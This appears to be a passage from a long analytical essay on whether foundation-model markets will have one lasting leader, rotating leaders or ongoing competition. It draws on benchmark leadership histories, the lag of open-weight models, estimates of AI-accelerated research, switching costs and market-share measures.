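Pre-emption is more plausible for things a leader can buy, such as a large order of scarce chips, exclusive data or a default placement. Google's payments to Apple come close to what the theory describes, since the highest bidder for an exclusive default is certain to get it and excludes the other bidders.

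A leader could also buy the challenger. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that pre-emptive patenting never happens if firms can sell their patents. An entrant that can develop the technology more efficiently wins the race, and then one firm sells its patent to the other, so the market ends up as a monopoly whichever firm sells. If AI companies could do the same, a better developer might win every race without customers getting a choice of supplier. Whether leaders replace one another therefore depends partly on whether regulators stop leaders and challengers from combining.

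### What one generation of models passes on to the next

Each generation is a fresh contest only if earlier work doesn't affect who wins. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that if a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, "no firm can ever pull ahead". Foundation models come closest to this condition when training methods change, because the change can make much of the leader's experience or data less useful. Researchers who change employers also reduce the leader's advantage.

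Customers also have to be willing to switch when a better model appears. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that switching between paid AI services rises around major model releases.

But a leader starts the next generation with chips, revenue, working research software, and knowledge of which experiments failed, all of which a newcomer lacks. It may also have distribution contracts and customers who are used to its product, and its models may speed up its research.

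Experience does not always favour the leader. Gilbert reports simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which both past and present research raise a firm's chance of success. If extra experience brings diminishing benefits, the follower always invests more than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows. If the benefits grow with experience, firms have more reason to keep accumulating it, although a follower that has accumulated enough will still try to catch up. AI that accelerates AI research would be an example of growing benefits. In models with little or no uncertainty, even a small lead can be decisive, because the other firms see that they can't win and drop out.

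How long a leader stays ahead depends heavily on how much its lead helps it win the next contest. Suppose that four developers compete and a new generation arrives every six months. The average number of generations in a reign is 1 divided by the leader's chance of losing the next contest. If leading gives no advantage, the leader has a 25% chance of winning the next contest, and the average reign lasts eight months. If leading raises that chance to 70%, the average reign lasts 20 months. At 90% it lasts five years, and at 95% it lasts ten years, which customers would find hard to tell from a permanent monopoly. Shorter reigns also mean more frequent contests, each of which renews the pressure to release quickly.

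Very short leads create a different problem for this view. Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2012) argues that firms have more reason to innovate when a better product wins profitable sales from rivals, and when competitors can't copy it quickly. If other developers match each new model within a few months, as Goldstein and Salib expect, the winner never becomes dominant. Dominant leaders will therefore replace one another only if each lead lasts long enough to win most of the market and recover the cost of the research, but not long enough to decide the next contest. That range is fairly narrow, and foundation models may not stay within it.

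### Why one year's figures can't settle the question

High profits can come from either temporary leadership or a lasting monopoly. Suppose four developers each spend $2 billion on a new generation of models and the winner earns $8 billion from it. Together they break even, but the winner has earned four times what it spent. Evans and Schmalensee compare such profits to a winning lottery ticket. A lasting monopolist that spends $2 billion on research and earns $8 billion from customers who have no alternative would report the same figures. Shelanski and Sidak point out that both explanations can be true of the same company.

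Market shares are no better at predicting which leaders will last another ten years. Evans and Schmalensee collected figures from around 2000 in which Palm had 66% of the market for handheld organisers, Sun had 66% of traditional workstations and Microsoft had 94% of operating systems for personal computers. Palm and Sun are no longer independent companies, while Windows still runs on most personal computers. Even Microsoft's survival as a leader is open to interpretation, because smartphones later took over much of what people had done on personal computers.

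A product's market share can also stay steady while firms compete to replace it. By 1990, MS-DOS had been the leading operating system for almost a decade, but Microsoft was in a fierce contest with IBM over its successor, and analysts disagreed about whether Windows or OS/2 would win. Windows won, so Microsoft remained the dominant firm with a new product.

Low prices are just as hard to interpret. Netscape gave its browser away because, as its co-founder Marc Andreessen put it, "market share now equals revenue later". A firm would do this whether it hoped for a few profitable years or a permanent monopoly. Evans and Schmalensee conclude that courts can't distinguish predatory spending from ordinary spending in a winner-take-all race. They would let a company defeat a charge of predation by proving that it was in such a race. Companies would then have a strong incentive to get their industries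 described as winner-take-all.

The market shares of AI models are uncertain. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers revenue, the volume of text processed, downloads and web traffic as possible measures. Companies deploy models in so many ways that comparable data for the whole market are hard to get.

Evans and Schmalensee suggest looking instead at whether several firms are investing heavily to gain or keep the lead, and whether informed observers are unsure who will win. This is a sensible test of whether a contest is open today, but not of whether it will stay open.

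### Aoki's six indices

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki, an economist at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a "dashboard" of six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. She wants to know whether challengers can still contest a leader's position and whether the leader can keep them out. AI is her main reference point. For foundation models, the evidence for each index might look like this:

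| Index | Signs of a temporary leader | Signs of a lasting one |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Its prices fall once rivals match its model | Its prices stay high after rivals match its model |
| Entry and scaling | New developers reach the frontier and win many customers | New developers appear but stay small |
| Innovation | Major advances come from several developers | Most major advances come from the leader |
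| Market mobility | Shares follow changes in the quality of models | Shares barely move when a rival has the better model |
| Switching | Customers can leave cheaply | Leaving costs customers time, money or stored data |
| Access to strategic inputs | Challengers can get chips, data and cloud services | The leader or its partners can withhold them |

Most of these signs involve changes over time, so the dashboard avoids the main weakness of a single share or profit figure. But the signs are hard to combine, because Aoki says the weights on the indices differ between technologies and over time. Suppose an industry scores 8 out of 10 for innovation and mobility, and 2 out of 10 for switching and access to inputs. Two analysts who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the leader is secure. One who puts three-quarters of the weight on the first pair gets 6.5, while one who puts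 three-quarters on the second pair gets 3.5.

Good scores on all six could still occur in a first contest that has not yet produced a winner. Evidence that leaders replace one another would have to include at least one case in which a supplier with most of the customers lost them to a developer with a better model. ChatGPT, which dominated US chatbot use in late 2024, is the obvious supplier to watch for such a loss.

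## Does a technical lead grow or fade?

If one supplier of foundation models is going to win, its technical lead should grow with each generation. If several suppliers will keep competing, leads should stay short or small. If leaders will replace one another, each should stay ahead long enough to win most customers, then lose its lead. Public rankings offer a first test of these predictions, although they cover only released models.

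### Who has led since 2023

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By that measure, three companies held the lead among public models up to the spring of 2026. (The dates for 2024 are approximate.)

| Lead began | Company | Models | Top score | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
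| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 and its updates | 126 for the first version | Over a year |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | A few months |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | The first reasoning models, then o3 and GPT-5 | 150 | About a year |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, then GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 70 days |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 days |
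| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | About three months |

Anthropic took the lead on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 set a new high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Fable 5.1 set another on 1 September. Both dates come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index.

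Many of these changes were close to ties. GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, but Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for each model is more than ten points wide. The top score rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so 0.7 points equals about three weeks of progress at that rate. Even OpenAI's year in front included a virtual tie in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 and o3 had 147.3.

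Leads this short count against both views that expect a dominant supplier. Nobody can win most of a market in 14 days, and a company with a compounding advantage should not have lost first place twice in about three months, as OpenAI did that winter. Anthropic has led since June, and its lead might still last longer than the earlier ones.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are useful for measuring how fast followers catch up, because anyone can download and test them. Raschka counts an open-weight model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model matched or beat its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open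 model. Lags measured on release day therefore make followers look closer than they usually are. Earlier models lagged by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) on the day they were released.

Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. It compares the 8 points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The gap in months and the gap in points can differ because leading models improve in jumps. If a closed model jumps from 145 to 153, an open model that later scores 146 counts as having caught up, though it is still 7 points behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

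Trends in the lag are easy to misread. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in one index and projected that open models would draw level on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for all years, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test eventually becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models, and the gap on it closes whether or not followers have caught up on harder work.

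Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that projection.

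Followers are further behind in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute put the lag in that field at four to seven months.

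A lag of three to seven months gives a leader only a short time to charge more. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

### Cheaper models and better algorithms

Followers also reduce the price of a given capability. On 1 September, by Mozilla's figures, an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on another Artificial Analysis index, at 30% of Fable 5's list price. A buyer who could accept slightly lower quality therefore saved 70% by waiting twelve weeks after Fable 5's release. The saving was smaller against the leading closed model, since the best open model scored three points lower and cost 60% as much. List prices are per unit of text, so users save less if the cheaper model writes more to reach the same answer.

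Better algorithms also make models cheaper to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing cost of reaching a given capability halves every four to five months, compared with every eight months in the Epoch AI estimate that Goldstein and Salib used. A capability that takes $1 billion of computing today would take about $640 million in three months and $170 million in a year.

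In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Fable, used more.

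Epoch AI's estimates show how much the computing needed to reach a given score can fall. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, though it calls that figure speculative. About six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 1/86 as many. Moonshot may also have learned from other companies' models, so better algorithms may not explain the whole difference.

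Whether algorithmic gains help followers depends on how soon followers learn of them. Suppose a leader has five times as much computing power as a follower, both triple their computing power every year, and new algorithms make each unit of computing power six times as productive every year. If both companies get the algorithms at once, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about seven months. Without algorithmic progress, it would need almost eighteen months. If the follower learns of each new algorithm a year late, it needs about fourteen months.

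Some algorithms favour large developers even when everyone has them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. On those figures, a small university group would gain almost nothing, but Moonshot, which already trains at more than half of 10^25, would get most of the benefit.

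The 10^26 figure can also understate what it takes to lead, because it leaves out the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Cheap training runs therefore help a company that copies methods more than one that has to discover them.

### Crowding on leaderboards

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study whether competition makes models more alike. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many comparisons with its rivals as it can. Developer i's payoff is:

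u_i = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(x_i)

Here N is the number of developers, θ_ik is developer i's level in skill k, and w_k is the weight of that skill. σ converts the gap between developer i's level and rival j's into i's chance of winning the comparison, and c(x_i) is the cost of i's total investment. Developers that turn money into skills in similar ways can end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise.

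The model also gives two conditions under which followers catch up: extra investment must bring smaller and smaller improvements, and a developer that trails in a skill must still have room to improve it. These conditions assume that much of the single-winner view is false. If a leader's models speed up its own research, extra investment might bring it larger and larger improvements, and the result would no longer apply.

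Raman and colleagues compared eight kinds of task using ratings from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The ratings covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They found that followers catch up fastest on the kinds of task where they are weakest. A developer that was 10 points further behind the leader on one kind of task improved on it by 4.8 points more with its next release.

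From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the advantage did not shrink just because the top companies released more models. A 100-point advantage means people prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

The models did not become interchangeable. Some developers kept the same strengths and weaknesses in every quarter. Cohere, for example, did better in creative writing than its overall level suggested. Use on OpenRouter also became less concentrated among developers. Raman and colleagues measured this by the "effective number" of developers, which is 4 if four developers have equal shares and close to 1 if one has nearly everything. That number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. However, OpenRouter's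 customers can change models easily, so they may spread their business more quickly than most customers do.

This is good evidence that several developers can stay close together with different products, as Goldstein and Salib expect, but weaker evidence about the most demanding work. LM Arena's voters compare answers, and once two models both answer well, voters can hardly tell them apart. One model might still be able to finish a week-long research project that the other can't.

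### Models that companies keep to themselves

Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the public scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that is three months behind the public version is six months behind the leader. The follower also can't train on the answers of a model it can't query. Anthropic has such models. Nesov mentions several unreleased ones in the chart Kaplan published, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal data on others.

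METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently thinks some of its advantage depends on secrecy.

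*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

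These estimates are fragile. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

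Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally put the speedup at about twelve times.

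Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. As AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power too. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If labour becomes four times as productive, progress speeds up about 2.1 times. If research computing power also quadruples, progress speeds up four times. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic. The rest comes from computing power, which rivals can also buy if they have the money and can get the chips.

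The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started that year and still being added to after METR's report. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case the figures reflect a follower catching up and then edging ahead.

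The rankings fit this account fairly well. In October 2025 Anthropic's best public model was about 3 ECI points behind GPT-5, and a year later the two companies were tied for first place. Anthropic's progress that year was about twice as fast as before, so OpenAI must also have been moving quickly for the gap to close by only about 3 points. Perhaps OpenAI got similar help from its own models, or perhaps Anthropic's methods spread. A year of faster research had not produced a runaway public lead. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025, so any compounding from AI assistance may have been only months old.

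### Limits on chips and on copying

Governments and leading companies can also slow followers down. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese developers, which make many of the best open-weight models. In the example above, where the follower has a fifth of the leader's computing power and new algorithms spread immediately, halving the follower's computing power adds about three months to its lag. The true effect could be larger, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so will discover fewer algorithms.

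How far followers lag evidently depends a good deal on skill, priorities and access to other companies' methods, as well as on chips. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Ergo, from Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies. By Raschka's measure, it was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi.

The American effort to stop distillation would lengthen the lag most if followers depend on better models' answers to learn how a new capability works. If followers use those answers only to save money, a ban would make following more expensive but might not make it much slower. A company can get a similar effect by keeping its best models private, which is easier to enforce than a ban but means giving up sales.

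### What would settle the matter

Public rankings can't show how far a company's private models are ahead of its rivals', and that gap matters most if AI is speeding up AI research. Some better evidence began to appear in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the history of his company's pretraining loss, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. It can cover unreleased models, but it misses any lead that comes from reinforcement learning. Two companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text.

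The most useful comparison would test each company's best internal model on the same day, on tasks that none of them had seen. If one company extended its lead over three or four generations while its rivals were also using AI heavily in their research, that would strongly support the single-winner view. If the gap stayed at a few months or less and prices fell soon after each advance, the market would look more like lasting competition among several suppliers. Succession would require a return to leads of about a year, like OpenAI's in 2023 and 2025, with a different company ahead each time and most customers switching to the better model.

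Outsiders would also need to know how much each company relies on AI for its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this, along with how they divide their computing power. If several developers did so, outsiders could see whether those that use AI most in their research also pull ahead.

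## Do apps, stored data and defaults hold customers to one supplier?

A supplier whose technical lead lasts only a few months can still keep its customers if they would lose too much by leaving. Windows kept its users partly because a rival system needed thousands of programs before most people would consider it. If AI platforms have a similar applications barrier, whichever supplier is ahead when customers adopt a platform could stay dominant long after others match its model.

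### Looking for the Windows loop

A program written for Windows could reach only people who had Windows, so software companies wrote for the system with the most users. Most software that uses foundation models can reach the same customers whichever model it uses. A legal research service, for example, might send each question through an API to a model on the supplier's computers. The lawyers who pay for the service need no account with the model's supplier, and may not know which model it is. The company selling the service can therefore choose a model for its quality and price, and gains nothing from choosing the one with the most users.

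The loop between apps and users could reappear inside chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting other companies offer apps within ChatGPT, so that a user can search for a home or design a poster without leaving the conversation. Because such an app reaches only people who use ChatGPT, app makers have a reason to favour the chatbot with the most users, and the apps they add give more people a reason to choose it.

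| Part of the loop | Windows | A model behind another company's app | Apps and agents inside a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an app can reach | Windows users | Anyone | That chatbot's users |
| What users gain when more apps appear | More programs to run | Nothing directly | More tasks the chatbot can do |
| Interfaces for app makers | Different on every system | Similar, and routing services hide many of the differences | Partly shared, through an open standard |
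| Cost of moving an app | High, because programmers must rewrite it | Usually low, but the company must test the app again | Low for the shared part, plus some work for each chatbot |

The strength of the barrier depends largely on how much it costs to move an app. In the hypothetical Windows example, a developer would adapt its program for a system with 5% of users only if porting was cheap. A chatbot with few users can likewise attract apps if moving them costs little.

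### What moves easily

Much of an AI application consists of instructions in ordinary language that tell the model its task and the rules to follow. A different model usually follows the same instructions fairly well, whereas a Windows program would not run at all on another operating system. But models differ in how they interpret instructions, so a company that switches must repeat its tests and rewrite the parts that the new model gets wrong.

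Connections to other software have also become easier to move. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to data and tools. The owner of a calendar or database writes one program, called a server, that describes what the tool can do and carries out requests. Any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. Connecting five assistants to twenty tools therefore takes 25 pieces of software, one for each assistant and one for each tool, instead of the 100 separate links needed without a common standard.

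OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and OpenAI also used it as the basis for apps inside ChatGPT. A new assistant can therefore use many of the connections that other companies built for its rivals. By contrast, IBM had to persuade software companies one by one to port their programs to OS/2.

Routing services go further and act much like the middleware in the Microsoft case. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenRouter gives programmers a single interface to hundreds of models. If a program's first choice of model fails, it can switch to another. OpenRouter charges 5.5% on purchases of credit. Navigator and Java, the middleware in the Microsoft case, never had enough APIs to support popular applications, but OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text by which suppliers measure use) in 2025.

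A router is most useful for features that all models share. Suppliers can offer some features only through their own interfaces, and an application that depends on those features is harder to move. The owner of a closed model can also refuse to sell it through a router. Demirer and colleagues knew of only one such service, OpenRouter, that had substantial business from companies, so most companies that want the option to switch must do more of the work themselves.

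### What stays behind

A chatbot that has stored details of a user's job, family and past projects can give better answers than one without them. The user can copy some of these details to a rival, since they are mostly text, but may not know everything the chatbot has stored.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, also need permission to read email, open files or spend money. A person who changes agents has to grant these permissions again and decide how far to trust the new one. At a company, security staff must also approve the supplier, connect the agent to internal records, decide what it may see on behalf of each employee, and check its work.

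These costs hold customers more effectively when technical leads are short. Suppose a rival's model is worth an extra $50,000 a month to a company and switching costs $300,000. If the company's present supplier will take a year to catch up, the better model is worth an extra $600,000 over that time, which is more than the cost of switching. If the supplier will catch up in four months, the better model is worth only an extra $200,000, so the company does better to wait. Customers may therefore stay with their present supplier even though the technical lead keeps passing from one supplier to another.

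But stored data and permissions do little to attract new customers, because one person's two years of conversations with ChatGPT don't make it better for anyone else. Popular apps that work in only one chatbot would do more to tip the market, because they would attract new customers as well as keep existing ones.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

A company that builds on a model also learns what the model does well, where it fails and how best to instruct it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* how this knowledge affects competition between suppliers.

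Their theory has two periods. In the first, an incumbent is the only supplier and chooses a high or low fee and how open to make its model. Openness means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. A customer builds an application on the model and decides how much work to put into adapting the model. In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the customer chooses between the two suppliers.

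The customer's experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the incumbent's model. The incumbent's openness makes it cheaper to adapt the entrant's, because the customer can reuse published tools and parts of its own testing and data preparation. The cost of building an application of quality Q in the second period is:

If it stays: cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

If it switches: cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

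Here c sets the general level of costs and Q₁ is how much people used the application in the first period. The number k measures how much the customer learned about the incumbent's model from that use. The incumbent's openness in the first period is η₁. In the second period, both suppliers make their models as open as they can, since there is no later contest to worry about, so η₂ is the same for both. If they also charge the same fee, the customer stays when:

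kQ₁ ≥ η₁

What the customer has learned about the incumbent's model must be worth at least as much as the public information that helps the customer leave. The incumbent has three strategies.

- **Harvest:** It charges the high fee, makes the model fully open to encourage use, and lets the customer leave in the second period.
- **Defend:** It charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the customer.
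- **Dominate:** It charges the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The incumbent can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the customer.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With those values, the best strategy changes as k rises.

| | Weak learning (k = 0.10) | Stronger learning (k = 0.21) | Strongest learning (k = 0.25) |
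|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.50 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| First-period use | 3.13 | 1.69 | 5.14 |
| Supplier in the second period | Entrant | Incumbent | Incumbent |
| Incumbent's profit over both periods | 7.81 | 8.05 | 9.00 |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning becomes more important. When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the customer only by closing its model so much that it would lose more revenue now than it would gain later. A low price and a fairly open model can also be part of a plan to keep customers, so they don't prove that customers are free to leave. (The name Dominate refers to keeping one customer, not to winning a whole market.)

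In this theory, a rule that forces suppliers to be fully open can leave society worse off. In the last column, such a rule would make the customer certain to leave, so the incumbent would stop charging the low fee and switch to Harvest. First-period use would fall from 5.14 to 3.13, while second-period use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear when customers can apply their experience to another supplier's model.

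The theory probably overstates how easily a supplier can hold a customer. It assumes that the customer considers only profit in the current period and so never avoids dependence in advance. Real companies sometimes do; for example, the coding tool Cursor combines models from several suppliers. The theory also assumes that models are equally capable, but a large enough gap in quality would outweigh the customer's experience.

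The theory also does not estimate k. Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment in which teams with different amounts of experience of one model adapt it to new tasks, aiming for the same quality. If experienced teams spent much less, and lost that advantage with another supplier's model, learning would be a source of lock-in. Plain-language instructions and shared connection standards should let teams transfer more of their experience between models.

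### How consumers behave

The card payments that Egan and colleagues studied show little sign that consumers feel tied to one supplier. Between 20% and 45% of a provider's subscribers are still paying it a year later, a lower rate than for many other subscription products. Consumers differ a lot on whether AI is worth paying for, but much less on which provider they prefer. They are also very sensitive to price.

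OpenAI was still far ahead. In April 2026, 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one of the four main services. OpenAI was paid by 2.4%, or roughly five in six of those paying, and Anthropic by only 0.5%, although its share was growing. Even a provider that keeps 45% of its subscribers has to replace 55 out of every 100 each year to stay the same size, so OpenAI's large share must come more from attracting customers, or winning them back, than from keeping them.

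Multi-homing, or using more than one service, was common but had declined as the services became more alike. Egan and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that the services are becoming substitutes, rather than that customers are growing more attached to one supplier. A person who once paid for one chatbot for writing and another for coding can now use either for both, and can drop whichever costs more.

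These figures exclude free users and businesses. Someone who stops paying may keep using the free version and its stored memory, and some people who cancel don't move to a rival. The figures are also less relevant to Anthropic, which gets about 20% of its revenue from consumers, than to OpenAI, which got about 60% from consumer subscriptions at the start of 2026.

*Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (Hovenkamp, 2026) warns against inferring market power from large shares in digital markets. Free products, easy switching and customers' use of several suppliers at once let shares change abruptly, and the growth of Grok and DeepSeek shows that leaders can be vulnerable. The warning seems right, but easy switching only makes a sudden change possible. As of April, most of ChatGPT's paying customers in the US had not moved to a developer with a better model. They would have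 moved if leaders were replacing one another in turn.

### How businesses behave

Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms put over 90% of their use through a single model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among models. The researchers counted models rather than suppliers, so a firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using more than one.

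Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. But new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model gained use mainly from older versions of Sonnet. Perhaps customers liked something particular about Anthropic's models, or had learned to work with them, as in Xu and colleagues' theory. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but their share stayed below 30%.

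Both datasets are biased. The OpenRouter data overstate how freely businesses in general switch. Azure's customers had fewer models to choose from because Azure did not offer Anthropic's during the study. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

The share of open-weight models on OpenRouter later rose sharply. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 it was 69.1% of the volume that could be traced to a named model. Tunguz is a technology investor, and the figure covers a single week. If it is comparable with the earlier one, many customers changed suppliers within months, but one would expect that to happen first on OpenRouter.

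CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), by the consultancy RBB Economics, concludes that the evidence on the wider market is consistent with effective competition, and says that startups are capturing most new revenue from applications. CCIA is a trade group that represents technology companies and opposes broad regulation in advance. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), by contrast, reports that regulators in Europe and the US worry about lock-in, high switching costs and the few platforms that control distribution.

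This disagreement arises partly because people are looking at different layers of the industry. One of the regulators' main concerns is Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The Justice Department is asking whether it could tie developers to Nvidia's chips and to CUDA, the software platform that runs on them. Programs written for CUDA need extra work before they run on other chips. This barrier is closer to the Windows one than anything in the market for models is. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip, cloud and AI companies.

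### Why market shares disagree

A different supplier can lead on each of the four measures that Thomas examines. Suppose supplier A sells 10 trillion tokens at $5 per million and supplier B sells 30 trillion at $0.50 per million. A earns $50 million and B earns $15 million, so A has 77% of the revenue even though B sells 75% of the tokens.

| Measure | Whom it favours | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
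| Revenue | Suppliers of expensive models | Free use, and open-weight models that companies run themselves |
| Tokens | Suppliers of cheap models, and models that write at length | How much each answer is worth to the customer |
| Downloads | Open-weight models | Closed models, and whether anyone uses a model after downloading it |
| Web traffic | Chatbots with many consumers | Use through phone apps, APIs and other companies' products |

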